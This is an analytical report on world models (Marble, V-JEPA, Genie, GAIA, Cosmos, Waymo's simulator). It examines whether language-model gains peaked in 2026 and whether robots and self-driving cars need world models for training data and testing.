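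World Labs has published little about Marble's training data or objective. The standard way to fit splats to photographs is to draw the scene from each photograph's viewpoint, compare the colours with the photograph's, and adjust the splats to reduce the difference. Marble can start from one picture, so it also has to invent what the picture doesn't show, such as the back of a cup or the rest of a kitchen. To do that, it must have learned from many other scenes.

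For the user, Marble is more like a design program than a game. Wallstreetcn reports that its Chisel tool lets designers lay out a rough model and have Marble add the detail. They can also extend a chosen part of a scene or join several worlds into a larger one.

Marble would output the kitchen with the cup on the table, or in mid-air if the user asked for that. The user could walk round the cup, but it would never fall, because the scene is static. To make it fall, someone would have to export the kitchen, separate the cup from the table, give it a weight and use a physics engine to calculate its motion. Under the narrow definition, Marble supplies a state, and other software has to supply the transition model.

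### Models without pictures: V-JEPA and AMI Labs

V-JEPA is Meta's video version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's design for learning from prediction without generating images. It learns by filling gaps. The training program hides large blocks of a video, an encoder turns the visible part into a latent representation, and a predictor uses this to predict the latent representation of the hidden part. A second network, the target encoder, processes the whole video and supplies the answer. The loss is the difference between the two:

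loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − target encoder(whole video) |

The program compares the predicted and actual representations only at the hidden positions, and it never compares pixels. A pixel loss would force the model to predict details such as the glaze on a cup and the grain of floorboards. Comparing representations instead lets the encoder leave out such details, since including them would only make its representations harder to predict.

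The same freedom allows a trivial solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same code. Suppose the hidden part of a video shows the cup either on the table, which the encoder represents as (1, 0), or on the floor, which it represents as (0, 1). If the visible part gives no clue which, the predictor can do no better than (0.5, 0.5), an average error of 0.5 per number. If the encoder instead gives every video the code (0, 0), the error falls to zero.

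Meta avoids this by making the target encoder a slowly updated copy of the main one. After each training step, the target encoder moves perhaps 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder, and the training program never adjusts it directly to reduce the loss. This removes the easiest route to collapse, in which both encoders shift together towards producing the same code for every input. Collapse is still possible, and researchers can only partly explain why it so rarely happens.

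LeCun and colleagues have also developed more direct penalties. One adds to the loss when any number in the code varies less than a set amount across a batch of different videos, so a code that never changes gets the full penalty. A second discourages two numbers from carrying the same information, because otherwise the encoder could avoid the first penalty by repeating one useful number hundreds of times.

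Gap-filling alone does not make V-JEPA action-conditioned, so Meta added a second training stage for V-JEPA 2 in 2025. According to *World Models and the multimodal AI stack*, an article on Amazon Web Services' website, the first stage used more than a million hours of internet video and the second used 62 hours of robot video. In the second stage, Meta kept the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, fixed and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor to predict the next representation from the current one and the robot arm's movement.

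V-JEPA 2 would predict the outcome of the cup scene as a long list of numbers. People can't watch this list like a video, but a small program trained to interpret it might detect that the cup is now on the floor. A robot's planning software could compare the list with the one for a cup still on the table and reject the push. AMI Labs is pursuing the same general approach, but had no product to describe when Morgan Stanley wrote about it.

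### Pixels or latent representations

LeCun and the developers of systems like Genie disagree about whether a world model should have to predict images accurately. The argument against requiring this is that usually only a small part of an image matters. A cup 60 pixels wide and 60 high fills just 0.4% of a 720p frame. If the training loss weights all pixels equally, a model can reduce it more by improving the tablecloth than by putting the cup in the right place. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* makes the same point with a football match, where someone picturing a goal doesn't need to imagine every blade of grass.

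Some details, such as where each shard will land, are also impossible to predict from a photograph. Older video models produced a single best guess and were trained to minimise its average error. If the cup was equally likely to roll left or right, they showed a half-transparent cup on both sides. This blur was once a powerful argument against predicting pixels. Diffusion models have greatly weakened that argument because they generate one possible future instead of averaging them, so the cup appears sharp and on one side. The remaining objection is that video models use computing power on every part of the frame, whether or not the task requires it, which AWS names as their main drawback.

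Predicting pixels has advantages too. The target is a recorded frame, which is fixed and so can't collapse. A person can look at the output and spot errors, such as the cup falling upwards. Many users, including players, film-makers and engineers, need the picture itself. Software that drives a car from camera images, for example, has to be tested on camera images. An encoder trained to drop unpredictable detail may also drop something important, such as a hairline crack in the cup.

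The two camps are closer in practice than this suggests. Genie 2 also predicts latent representations, and turns them into pixels only at the end. Its autoencoder had to keep enough information to rebuild the picture, while V-JEPA's encoder had to keep only what helps prediction. The camps therefore disagree about what the compressed description should preserve. Fast-WAM, the robot system that predicted video in training and skipped it in use, points to a compromise. Its results suggest that pixels can be a good training signal even when the system doesn't have to generate them in use.

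None of this evidence shows which method is better in general, and the answer probably depends on the customer. LeCun could be right about robots and still lose most of the early market if the first customers for world models want visual output.

### Video prediction: GAIA and Cosmos Predict

Predictive generative models take a recording of a real scene and continue it. Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained its road model GAIA-2, released in 2025, on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. The model has 8.4 billion parameters and generates matching video for up to five cameras on the same car, at 448 by 960 pixels each. An engineer can set the car's speed and steering, the positions of other road users, the weather and the time of day, then test how the driving software responds. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters. GAIA's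 training data doesn't cover kitchens, so the closest it could come to the example is a cup falling from a café table beside the road.

Nvidia's Cosmos Predict covers a wider range of scenes. In *Cosmos 3* (June 2026), Nvidia merged it with the rest of the Cosmos line. For training, the company started with 3 billion raw videos and 7.8 billion images. It cut the videos into clips, removed duplicates and rejected split screens, static shots and other poor material, which left 347.7 million clips and 767 million images. Later training stages added robot, driving and first-person recordings that included the actions taken. Nvidia designed the model in three sizes (4, 16 and 64 billion parameters) and released the two larger ones for anyone to download.

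Cosmos 3 compresses four frames of video into one time step, and each block of 32 by 32 pixels into one token. At 720p, each step is therefore about 900 tokens (40 × 22.5). One second of video at 24 frames per second is six steps, or about 5,400 tokens, and the cup's fall takes a little over two steps.

The training objective is called flow matching. The program takes a number x from a compressed video and a random number n, and mixes them:

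z = (1 − t)x + tn

Here t is between 0 (all video) and 1 (all noise). The model receives z, t, the text and any earlier frames, and predicts the direction from video to noise, which is n − x. If x is 2, n is −1 and t is 0.5, then z is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. A prediction of −2.6 is off by 0.4, so its squared error is 0.16. To generate video, the model starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction. From −1, two half-steps lead to 0.5 and then to 2, the original value.

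The same network can do three jobs with actions, depending on which part of the input Nvidia replaces with noise. With clean actions and noisy future frames, it predicts the result of an action, such as a cup going over the edge when a hand moves 5 cm. With clean frames and noisy actions, it infers the action from the video, such as the push that made the cup fall. With noise in both, it acts as a robot's controller, producing a movement and a video of the expected result. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) treats choosing an action as, in many ways, the inverse of rendering its result, and *Cosmos 3* shows that one set of parameters can do both.

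### Simulation data engines: Cosmos Transfer

Cosmos Transfer turns the output of a conventional simulator into realistic video. The simulator uses a physics engine to calculate how the cup falls, then outputs a plain video of the geometry, such as a depth map, in which each pixel's brightness shows how far that point is from the camera. Cosmos Transfer also accepts outlines, blurred footage and maps that label each object.

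Cosmos 3 does this with the same network, arranged differently. The model receives the depth video without added noise, while the realistic video starts as pure noise. It then removes that noise, following the depth video frame by frame. Training pairs are easy to make because software can extract outlines and depth from almost any ordinary video, and the model can then learn to recreate the original video from them.

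A robotics company could produce a hundred videos from one simulated fall, with variations such as a china cup at noon, a steel mug at dusk, or a paper cup under a flickering light. In all of them the cup would be 7.7 cm below the table's edge after three frames, because the physics engine calculated that position. Having the engine determine the motion is the method's main attraction, but it also limits what the method can do. If the engine has no rules for breaking china, the depth video will show an intact cup on the floor. Cosmos Transfer must then either show an intact cup too or depart from its instructions.

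The physics engine predicts what happens next, and Cosmos Transfer predicts only what the result would look like to a camera. That is valuable for training robots that rely on cameras.

### Systems that fit more than one category

Most of these systems belong in at least two of Morgan Stanley's categories:

| System | Category in the note | Other categories it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Genie | Interactive | Video prediction, because it continues a scene frame by frame |
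| Marble | 3D scenes | Simulation data, because it exports scenes to a robot simulator |
| V-JEPA 2 | Non-generative | Partly interactive, because its robot version takes actions |
| GAIA | Video prediction | Interactive, because engineers set the car's speed and steering |
| Cosmos 3 | Video prediction and simulation data | Interactive, because it can take actions |

The categories overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Interactive" describes a model's input, "3D" its output and "non-generative" its training loss, while the last two categories depend more on how the customer wants to use the result. Waymo's simulator fits several of them. Its cars use it to practice encounters with tornadoes and elephants, according to *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, an essay on world models in robotics. It is built on Genie 3, an interactive model, has the same subject as GAIA, and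 is meant to supply simulated experience.

Other classifications divide world models differently. The *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* newsletter lists Cosmos Predict as an action-controlled model, the category in which Morgan Stanley would put Genie. AWS also has five categories, but puts Cosmos and Genie together and separates LeCun's architecture from other models that predict in latent space. Odyssey groups Genie with LeCun's proposal because it sees both as predicting a change from an action.

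Products released since the note mix the kinds of world model further. In May 2026 Google added real places from Street View to Genie, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. This partly ties an interactive model to a fixed location, the way a 3D scene is tied to one. Google DeepMind is also using Genie 4 to experiment with robot tasks in which Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, writes a plan and passes each step to the simulation as a caption.

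In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (November 2026), Nvidia went furthest, converting the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 into simulators that respond as they run. The original model generates a whole clip at once, so each frame can draw on later ones. This rules out live use, because later frames depend on keys the player hasn't pressed yet. Nvidia restricted each chunk of video to information from the present and the past, trained the model to continue from its own output, and cut the computation needed for each chunk. Some delay is unavoidable because the model needs all the actions for a chunk before it can start, and the shortest chunk covers four frames, or a sixth of a second at 24 frames a second.

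Nvidia made three versions. One responds to camera and robot-arm movements, as Genie responds to key presses. Another follows the state of an external simulator, as Cosmos Transfer does. The third, like GAIA, generates matching views from several cameras on a car, and it also generates lidar data, the laser measurements that many self-driving cars use. Nvidia cautions that testing robot or driving software inside these simulators would need separate validation.

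All three come from the same base model and the same basic training recipe, so the interactive, predictive and data-engine categories now describe uses of one technology. Marble and V-JEPA are still technically different, because Marble builds permanent geometry and V-JEPA doesn't produce pictures. An estimate of the world-model market that gave each of the five categories its own revenue would count Cosmos three times.

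## Whether language models have stopped improving

According to Wallstreetcn's summary of Jonas's note, the forecast's first premise is that the gains from LLMs are peaking. "Peaking" could mean that new models are no more capable than old ones, that models keep improving but each improvement takes more computing and money than the last, or that models get better at text and code but this does little for robots and other physical tasks.

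The difference matters to investors. After a plateau, the companies that build LLMs would have to compete mainly on price. Rising costs would hurt them only once customers stopped paying for the improvements. Poor transfer need not hurt them at all, but it would leave room for another technology, which is close to what Jonas argued. Each meaning also needs its own evidence:

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
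|---|---|---|
| Plateau | New models score no higher on tests that still have room to rise, and finish no more real work | Scores and completed work keep rising |
| Rising costs | Each equal gain takes more computing or money than the one before | Equal gains take the same amount or less |
| Poor transfer | A robot does no better when its developers give it a newer LLM | Better LLMs make robots better, with no separate model of physical consequences |

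A model can score far below the human standard and still be improving fast, so a low score is not evidence of a plateau. Scores will also level off on a test that models have nearly mastered, even if the models are still improving, because no model can score above 100%.

### What others at Morgan Stanley expected

In its other report of March 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast a jump in model capabilities between April and June. It told clients that the market was not ready for this "non-linear increase", according to an extract in Supercar Blondie's *Morgan Stanley warns a major AI breakthrough will happen in 2026*. Some of the report's evidence appears in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*. Executives at American AI labs were telling investors to expect progress that would "shock" them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 83.0% on GDPVal, a test that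 compares a model's work on professional tasks with a human expert's.

Stephen Byrd leads the bank's thematic research. In Morgan Stanley's podcast episode *AI's Tangible Wins and Disruption* (2026), recorded on 5 March, he called the continuing improvement of LLMs perhaps the most important lesson of the bank's technology conference. A week earlier he had said that the five biggest American developers had assembled about ten times as much computing power as they used to train their previous models. The April-to-June date came from tracking their chip purchases, and he admitted that it was partly speculation.

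By the end of April, Byrd thought the forecast was coming true, and answered "Absolutely" when Wigg asked whether the new models were bearing out Byrd's optimistic case. But the extract from the March report gives no test or score for judging the forecast, so almost any strong new model would have seemed to confirm it. Byrd's view also favoured shares in companies that build AI infrastructure, which the team was already enthusiastic about.

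E*TRADE has given individual investors the same message, that AI capabilities should keep improving "at a non-linear pace".

### Ten times the computing for twice the ability

Byrd's forecast relied on the rule of thumb that a model becomes about twice as capable if its developer uses ten times as much computing to train it. Lichtenberg reports that the bank's researchers cited an interview with Elon Musk for this rule and said the evidence still supported it. Wigg and Byrd present it as a "very clear scaling law" from the last couple of years.

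As a formula, the rule is:

ability ∝ compute^0.3

The exponent is 0.3 because 10^0.3 is about 2. Starting from a model with one unit of each, the rule gives:

| Training compute | Ability | Extra compute for this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 900 |

Morgan Stanley's optimists predicted a leap using the rule that ten times the compute doubles a model's ability. The same rule implies that each further unit of ability takes more compute. If a model starts with one unit of each, the first doubling adds one unit of ability for 9 more units of compute. The second adds two units of ability for 90, or 45 each, which is five times as much per unit. Even a 10% improvement takes about 37% more compute.

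"Non-linear" is an odd word here, since the curve flattens as compute grows. The leap comes from the extra compute. If developers used ten times as much every two years, ability would double every two years, growing exponentially. Under the same rule, progress would stop if they stopped adding compute. Cheaper chips would keep spending from rising as fast as compute (at half the price per calculation, ten times the compute costs five times as much), but electricity may be harder to find. The same March report projected that American data centres would be short of 9 to 18 gigawatts through 2028, or 12% to 25% of what they need.

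The rule also doesn't define "twice as capable". A model that scores 83% on GDPVal can't double its score, though it could halve its shortfall from 17% to 8.5%. The length of the tasks a model can complete, however, can double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, measured tasks by how long they take a human professional. The length of tasks that leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. If Byrd meant task length, the predicted leap amounted to about seven months of progress at that rate.

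Training compute explains only part of the recent gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch could not separate the effects of several changes that arrived at about the same time, including more computation while the model answers and more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results.

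### Evidence about a plateau

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested for acceleration in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It used four measures: its own index of many benchmarks, METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. Progress had sped up on the first three, where reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a straight line fitted best. Models were therefore still improving at a constant rate on that test, and none of the four measures had reached a plateau.

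Epoch's index has continued to rise since then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in autumn 2026. The top score of these models therefore rose 20 points in fourteen months, then 16 points in roughly the same time. This might be a slight slowdown, but three models are too few to establish one. The gains are also uneven. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

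Some tests can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and describes this as the limit of what the test can measure. Future results on it will look like a plateau. Other tests left plenty of room for improvement until recently. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

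Open problems in mathematics have no such ceiling. In March, Byrd cited a problem that three physicists had solved with an LLM as an example of creative progress. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries by its models. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly certain logic puzzles become impractical for a computer as they grow. The others concerned the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. By then people were struggling to understand the models' results as fast as they were produced, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

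Ordinary work is a better guide to revenue than famous theorems. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much of the company's own research its software agents could do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
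|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In the seven months after the gains were supposedly peaking, the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 for the longer ones. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which would affect the comparison, but the change would have to be large to produce such an increase. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

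Google DeepMind described steadier progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, and the company reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its own work. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation. These results don't support claims of explosive progress, but the index was still rising.

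Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks use only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them. They therefore gave models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and marked the results as they would an employee's. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

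Language models can fall short of a standard and still be improving. Hong and colleagues recall that, in an earlier trial, AI failed every task that the Epoch researcher Anson Ho took from his own job. Ho still forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

The best argument for a slowdown compares real work with the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that an agent can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). Those lengths are compatible with agents finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because 80% is a much stricter requirement. Some of the tasks may also have been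 impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even by Naam's account, OpenAI's figure grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the well-known forecasts predicted. Those forecasts may well be wrong, but that would not mean that language models have stopped improving.

### What the gains cost

The compute rule is about training costs, but customers notice the cost of running a model, which is high for the top models. Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the index. The model generated 275 million tokens during the evaluation, almost four times as many as the median model.

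Wigg and Byrd used much lower costs in April. In their example, an LLM replaces an hour and a half of human work and saves $55, while a million tokens cost about $5. A fairly complex task used only tens of thousands of tokens, so at 50,000 it would cost 25 cents. If the same task cost $26.54, the model would have to succeed at least 48% of the time (26.54 ÷ 55) to be worth using, not counting the time spent checking its work. Benchmark tasks aren't typical office tasks, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the best model can no longer be assumed to save money. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2.

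The price of a given level of ability can fall while the best model stays expensive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and generates text up to 30% faster. Mowshowitz also thinks Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Progress in the best models may therefore look like a plateau to customers with easy tasks, because those tasks no longer need a better model.

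Customers with hard tasks are still paying. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use of agents by AI researchers at $23,000 a day. Costs are probably rising in the narrow sense of the compute rule, and DeepMind's explanation for Argon's score fits that. But the rule describes the whole period in which LLMs went from curiosities to a huge business. Rising costs could end that growth if money or electricity ran short, but they are no reason to put the peak in 2026.

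### Whether the gains reach the physical world

The argument that LLMs transfer poorly starts with how they learn. In *When AI Learns How the World Works*, Lee and Keyserling argue that LLMs understand the world secondhand, through what people have written about it. In *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that a model can fluently explain that a falling glass will shatter but has no sense of the glass's weight or path.

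Martial Hebert, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on robotics for more than forty years, says in O'Brien (2026), *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. Doing so requires accounting for the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the forces where fingers meet the cup, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word. People with a sore knee adjust their walk without thinking about it. Hebert attributes this to a general model of movement somewhere in the brain and nervous system, and people don't acquire that model by reading.

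LeCun has long argued that making LLMs bigger will not produce general intelligence, and wants systems that can "predict the consequences of [their] own actions". Li holds that intelligence requires an understanding of how objects occupy space, affect one another and change over time. She thinks models that aim mainly at visual quality can't teach robots much. LeCun, Li and Louis Castricato, the former LLM researcher who thinks only applications remain, all have companies that would profit if they were right. Hebert's argument is harder to discount as self-interested.

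The strongest argument for poor transfer is that LLMs' rapid gains in coding and mathematics came from clear feedback, as Lee and Keyserling argue. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a developer can reward the model immediately and repeat this millions of times. No one is doing the same for physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass. Epoch AI similarly found that the three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much.

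A thousand computers can run a million one-second coding tests in about 17 minutes, while one robot that needs 30 seconds to try to pick up a glass would take 347 days to make a million attempts. Success at proving theorems is weak evidence that a model will soon handle physical objects, because the process that produced the theorems depends on fast tests that physical work lacks.

Lee and Keyserling see the value of world models in simulation, which could supply the missing attempts. They count models of social worlds as well as physical ones. In their examples, a physical model simulates how a hurricane season would affect a reinsurer's losses, and a social model forecasts how a policy change would spread through markets. But they concede that rewards are hard to design when success is poorly defined or comes late. They also warn that training on video teaches a system how things look rather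 than how they feel. That objection applies to world models as much as to LLMs, because a world model trained only on video can't feel the weight of a glass either.

The main reply to all this is that developers have trained leading LLMs on visual media as well as books and news articles, as O'Brien notes. Current models take in images and video, and they can work out how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions, at least on a screen. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by putting a model in new, game-like environments that it has to explore. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to both OpenAI and the newsletter Latent Space. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model also used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

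This is a serious problem for the broader claim in Lee and Keyserling's paper that LLMs struggle to reason through consequences. A model that can master a strange game by experimenting can learn something about what its actions do. Google DeepMind also relies on that kind of ability when it has a Gemini model plan events inside Genie 4.

The narrower claim about physical tasks holds up better. A game on a screen doesn't require a player to handle slippery objects or a cup that gets heavier as it fills with water. Video adds a lot of information about shapes and motion but leaves out force and touch. Speed is another obstacle. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 takes more than four minutes to begin its answer on Artificial Analysis's tests, whereas a cup falls from a table in 0.39 seconds. Faster models exist, and many robot controllers are built on LLMs trained with images, but developers have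 to add robot data to teach them to move.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but its definition is limited to intellectual tasks on a computer and excludes interacting with the physical world. Even the strongest claims for LLMs are therefore compatible with the argument that their abilities transfer poorly to the physical world.

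The evidence from 2026 rules out one of the three meanings, a plateau. Rising costs are likely, but costs have been rising since the boom began. Poor transfer is still a problem in one respect, because progress on a screen has not by itself given machines reliable physical skill so far. Nobody has proved that this gap is permanent. Lee and Keyserling expect the most capable systems to combine LLMs with world models. They expect world models to remain a fraction of AI investment in the near term.

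## Whether robots and cars need world models

The forecast's second premise is that physical tasks need what world models supply. The weakness of language models with physical objects doesn't prove this, because a robot might manage without either technology. The answer also depends on what developers want the predictions for. They can use a world model to make training data, to test a controller before they put it in a real machine, or to choose actions while the machine is running. (A controller, which researchers usually call a policy, is the program that decides how a robot or car moves.) Each use has its own competition:

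| Use | What the world model does | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Making training data | Generates examples for the controller to learn from | Recordings of real machines, or a simulator with hand-written rules |
| Testing | Stands in for the real world while the controller runs | Trials on real machines, or a simulator with hand-written rules |
| Choosing actions | Predicts the result of each possible action as the machine works | A controller that goes straight from images to movements |

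A world model is necessary only where the alternatives can't do the job, but it can be worth buying elsewhere if it saves enough time or money.

### Making training data

Most robotics companies train their machines by demonstration, according to AWS. A person steers the robot through a task, and the robot learns to copy the recorded movements. These recordings are scarce. One collection from 34 laboratories has about a million of them, while GPT-4 was trained on around 13 trillion tokens of text. In an interview for Sharon Goldman's *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* (2026), Ming-Yu Liu of Nvidia therefore describes a world model as a "generative training facility".

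Morgan Stanley's note cites research in which robots did about as well with generated data as with real data. Wallstreetcn doesn't name the study. The best match is *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month as the note and makes the same claim in similar words, but Jonas's team may have meant another study.

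Wang and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot, ALOHA, as it moved objects around in no particular order. For each task, they made about 600 recordings of about 20 seconds each, which took one person around six hours. They used these recordings to train a small action-conditioned model that predicts video. A person then used a keyboard or a hand-operated device to steer the robot in the predicted video to pick up a mug. The computer saved each session as a demonstration.

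The test compared controllers that had learned from exactly 100 demonstrations, with the generated share ranging from none to all. There were five tasks. The robot had to push a T-shaped block into position (once in a conventional simulator and once for real), sweep small pieces into a tray, put a mug on a plate, and thread a rope through clips. Scores gave credit for partial success, so grasping the mug without placing it earned one point out of two. The average scores for three of the four controllers were:

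| Controller | Only generated demonstrations | Only real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues call these results comparable, which is fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT, two relatively small controllers. But π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the American company Physical Intelligence, lost almost 16 points. The real-world results are also imprecise, because each controller had only ten trials for each task and data mixture. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten trials could have a true success rate between about 44% and 97%.

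The study also matched the number of demonstrations without matching the work needed to produce them. To replace 100 real demonstrations, the researchers first needed 600 real recordings, and a person still had to perform every generated demonstration. The world model would save work later if it supplied thousands more demonstrations or let people without a robot contribute. In a separate test, ACT and Diffusion Policy improved at about the same rate whether their extra demonstrations came from the world model or from MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. This supports the world model's quality, but the conventional simulator was just as good for that task.

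Later work has had similar results in other settings. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) tested a world model that predicts touch readings from a robot's hand as well as camera images. A controller trained on 200 real recordings averaged 0.731 over four tasks on a physical robot. With 100 real and 100 synthetic recordings, it averaged 0.694, 95% as much. The synthetic recordings reused the movements from real ones and replaced only the later images and touch readings, so the experiment tested the model's accuracy but saved no robot time. The researchers concluded that the value of such data depends on the controller and the task.

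In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026), World Labs reported that robots learned to plug in cables, move test tubes and pick single pencils out of a pile without any real-world training data, and that some then worked for an hour without help. The company says simulation can be a primary source of training experience, whereas Morgan Stanley expected it to supplement real data in the near term. But World Labs gives no success rates for these tasks, and its claim to have used no real-world data covers only the controller's training. To build each simulation, the company first records the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task. It also combines generated scenes with other simulation techniques.

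This is also not an independent replication of the March study. The technology came from SceniX, a startup that World Labs had acquired a week earlier. The study's last-named author, Yunzhu Li, joined Fei-Fei Li to discuss the acquisition.

Generated data may be more valuable for tasks that nobody has demonstrated. Nvidia's DreamGen project uses a video model to generate footage of a robot doing something new, and a second model to infer the movements that would produce the footage. Nvidia reports that a humanoid robot learned 22 new actions in ten new environments, with 50 generated recordings per task. The real recordings used to train the video model covered only picking things up and putting them down, in one environment. Nvidia's GR00T N1 robot model, trained on those recordings alone, scored 0% on most of the new tasks, so even a mediocre success rate with generated data is useful.

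A controller can also practise inside a world model by trial and error. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), this led to higher success on a real robot than practice in a conventional simulator on three of four tasks. But much of the imagined practice may be worthless. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) generated 3,000 attempts at emptying a bin in each of two rounds and kept only those that made progress and matched the commanded movements. That left 553 attempts (18%) in the first round and 365 (12%) in the second. The controller's success rate, measured in simulation, rose from 52% to 65%. With the same budget, practice in an older, weaker world model raised it only to 57%.

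Car developers use simulated practice too. Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, trains its system through tens of millions of interactions inside a world model, according to 黄 (2026) in *物理AI的船票,藏在世界模型里*. 黄 says the system learned to handle difficult left turns better than one that imitates human drivers, but the article is promotional in tone and gives no figures for the comparison.

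World models are therefore helpful for training data, but not necessary. Real demonstrations work at least as well when a company can afford them. Conventional simulators are still the most widely used kind in robotics because, according to This Week in Robotic Learning, most learned models aren't yet good enough to be useful. World models are most promising for tasks that have no demonstrations and for materials, such as rope, whose behaviour is hard to write down as rules.

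### Waymo's virtual miles

Self-driving companies have the strongest reason to test in simulation, because the most dangerous situations are rare. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have come up about twice. To test new software on a thousand such events, the company would have to drive 100 billion miles. In a simulator, engineers can start each test a few seconds before the danger appears.

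That month Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, its adaptation of Genie 3. Most driving simulators are trained only on a company's own road recordings, but Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The driving software can run in the simulation as it would on a road. It receives the simulated sensor data and chooses a movement, and the world model generates what the sensors would detect next.

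Engineers can start from a recorded trip and change the car's driving, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, or type a request for a scene. Waymo used typed requests to make scenes of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own cameras and lidar would have recorded.

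Changing the car's route is hard in a simulator that reconstructs a scene from recordings, for example with Gaussian splats, because the reconstruction has gaps wherever the original cameras didn't look. Waymo's model fills these gaps by generating what is likely to be there. The scene stays realistic, but engineers have no recording to check the generated parts against, and those are the parts they most want to explore.

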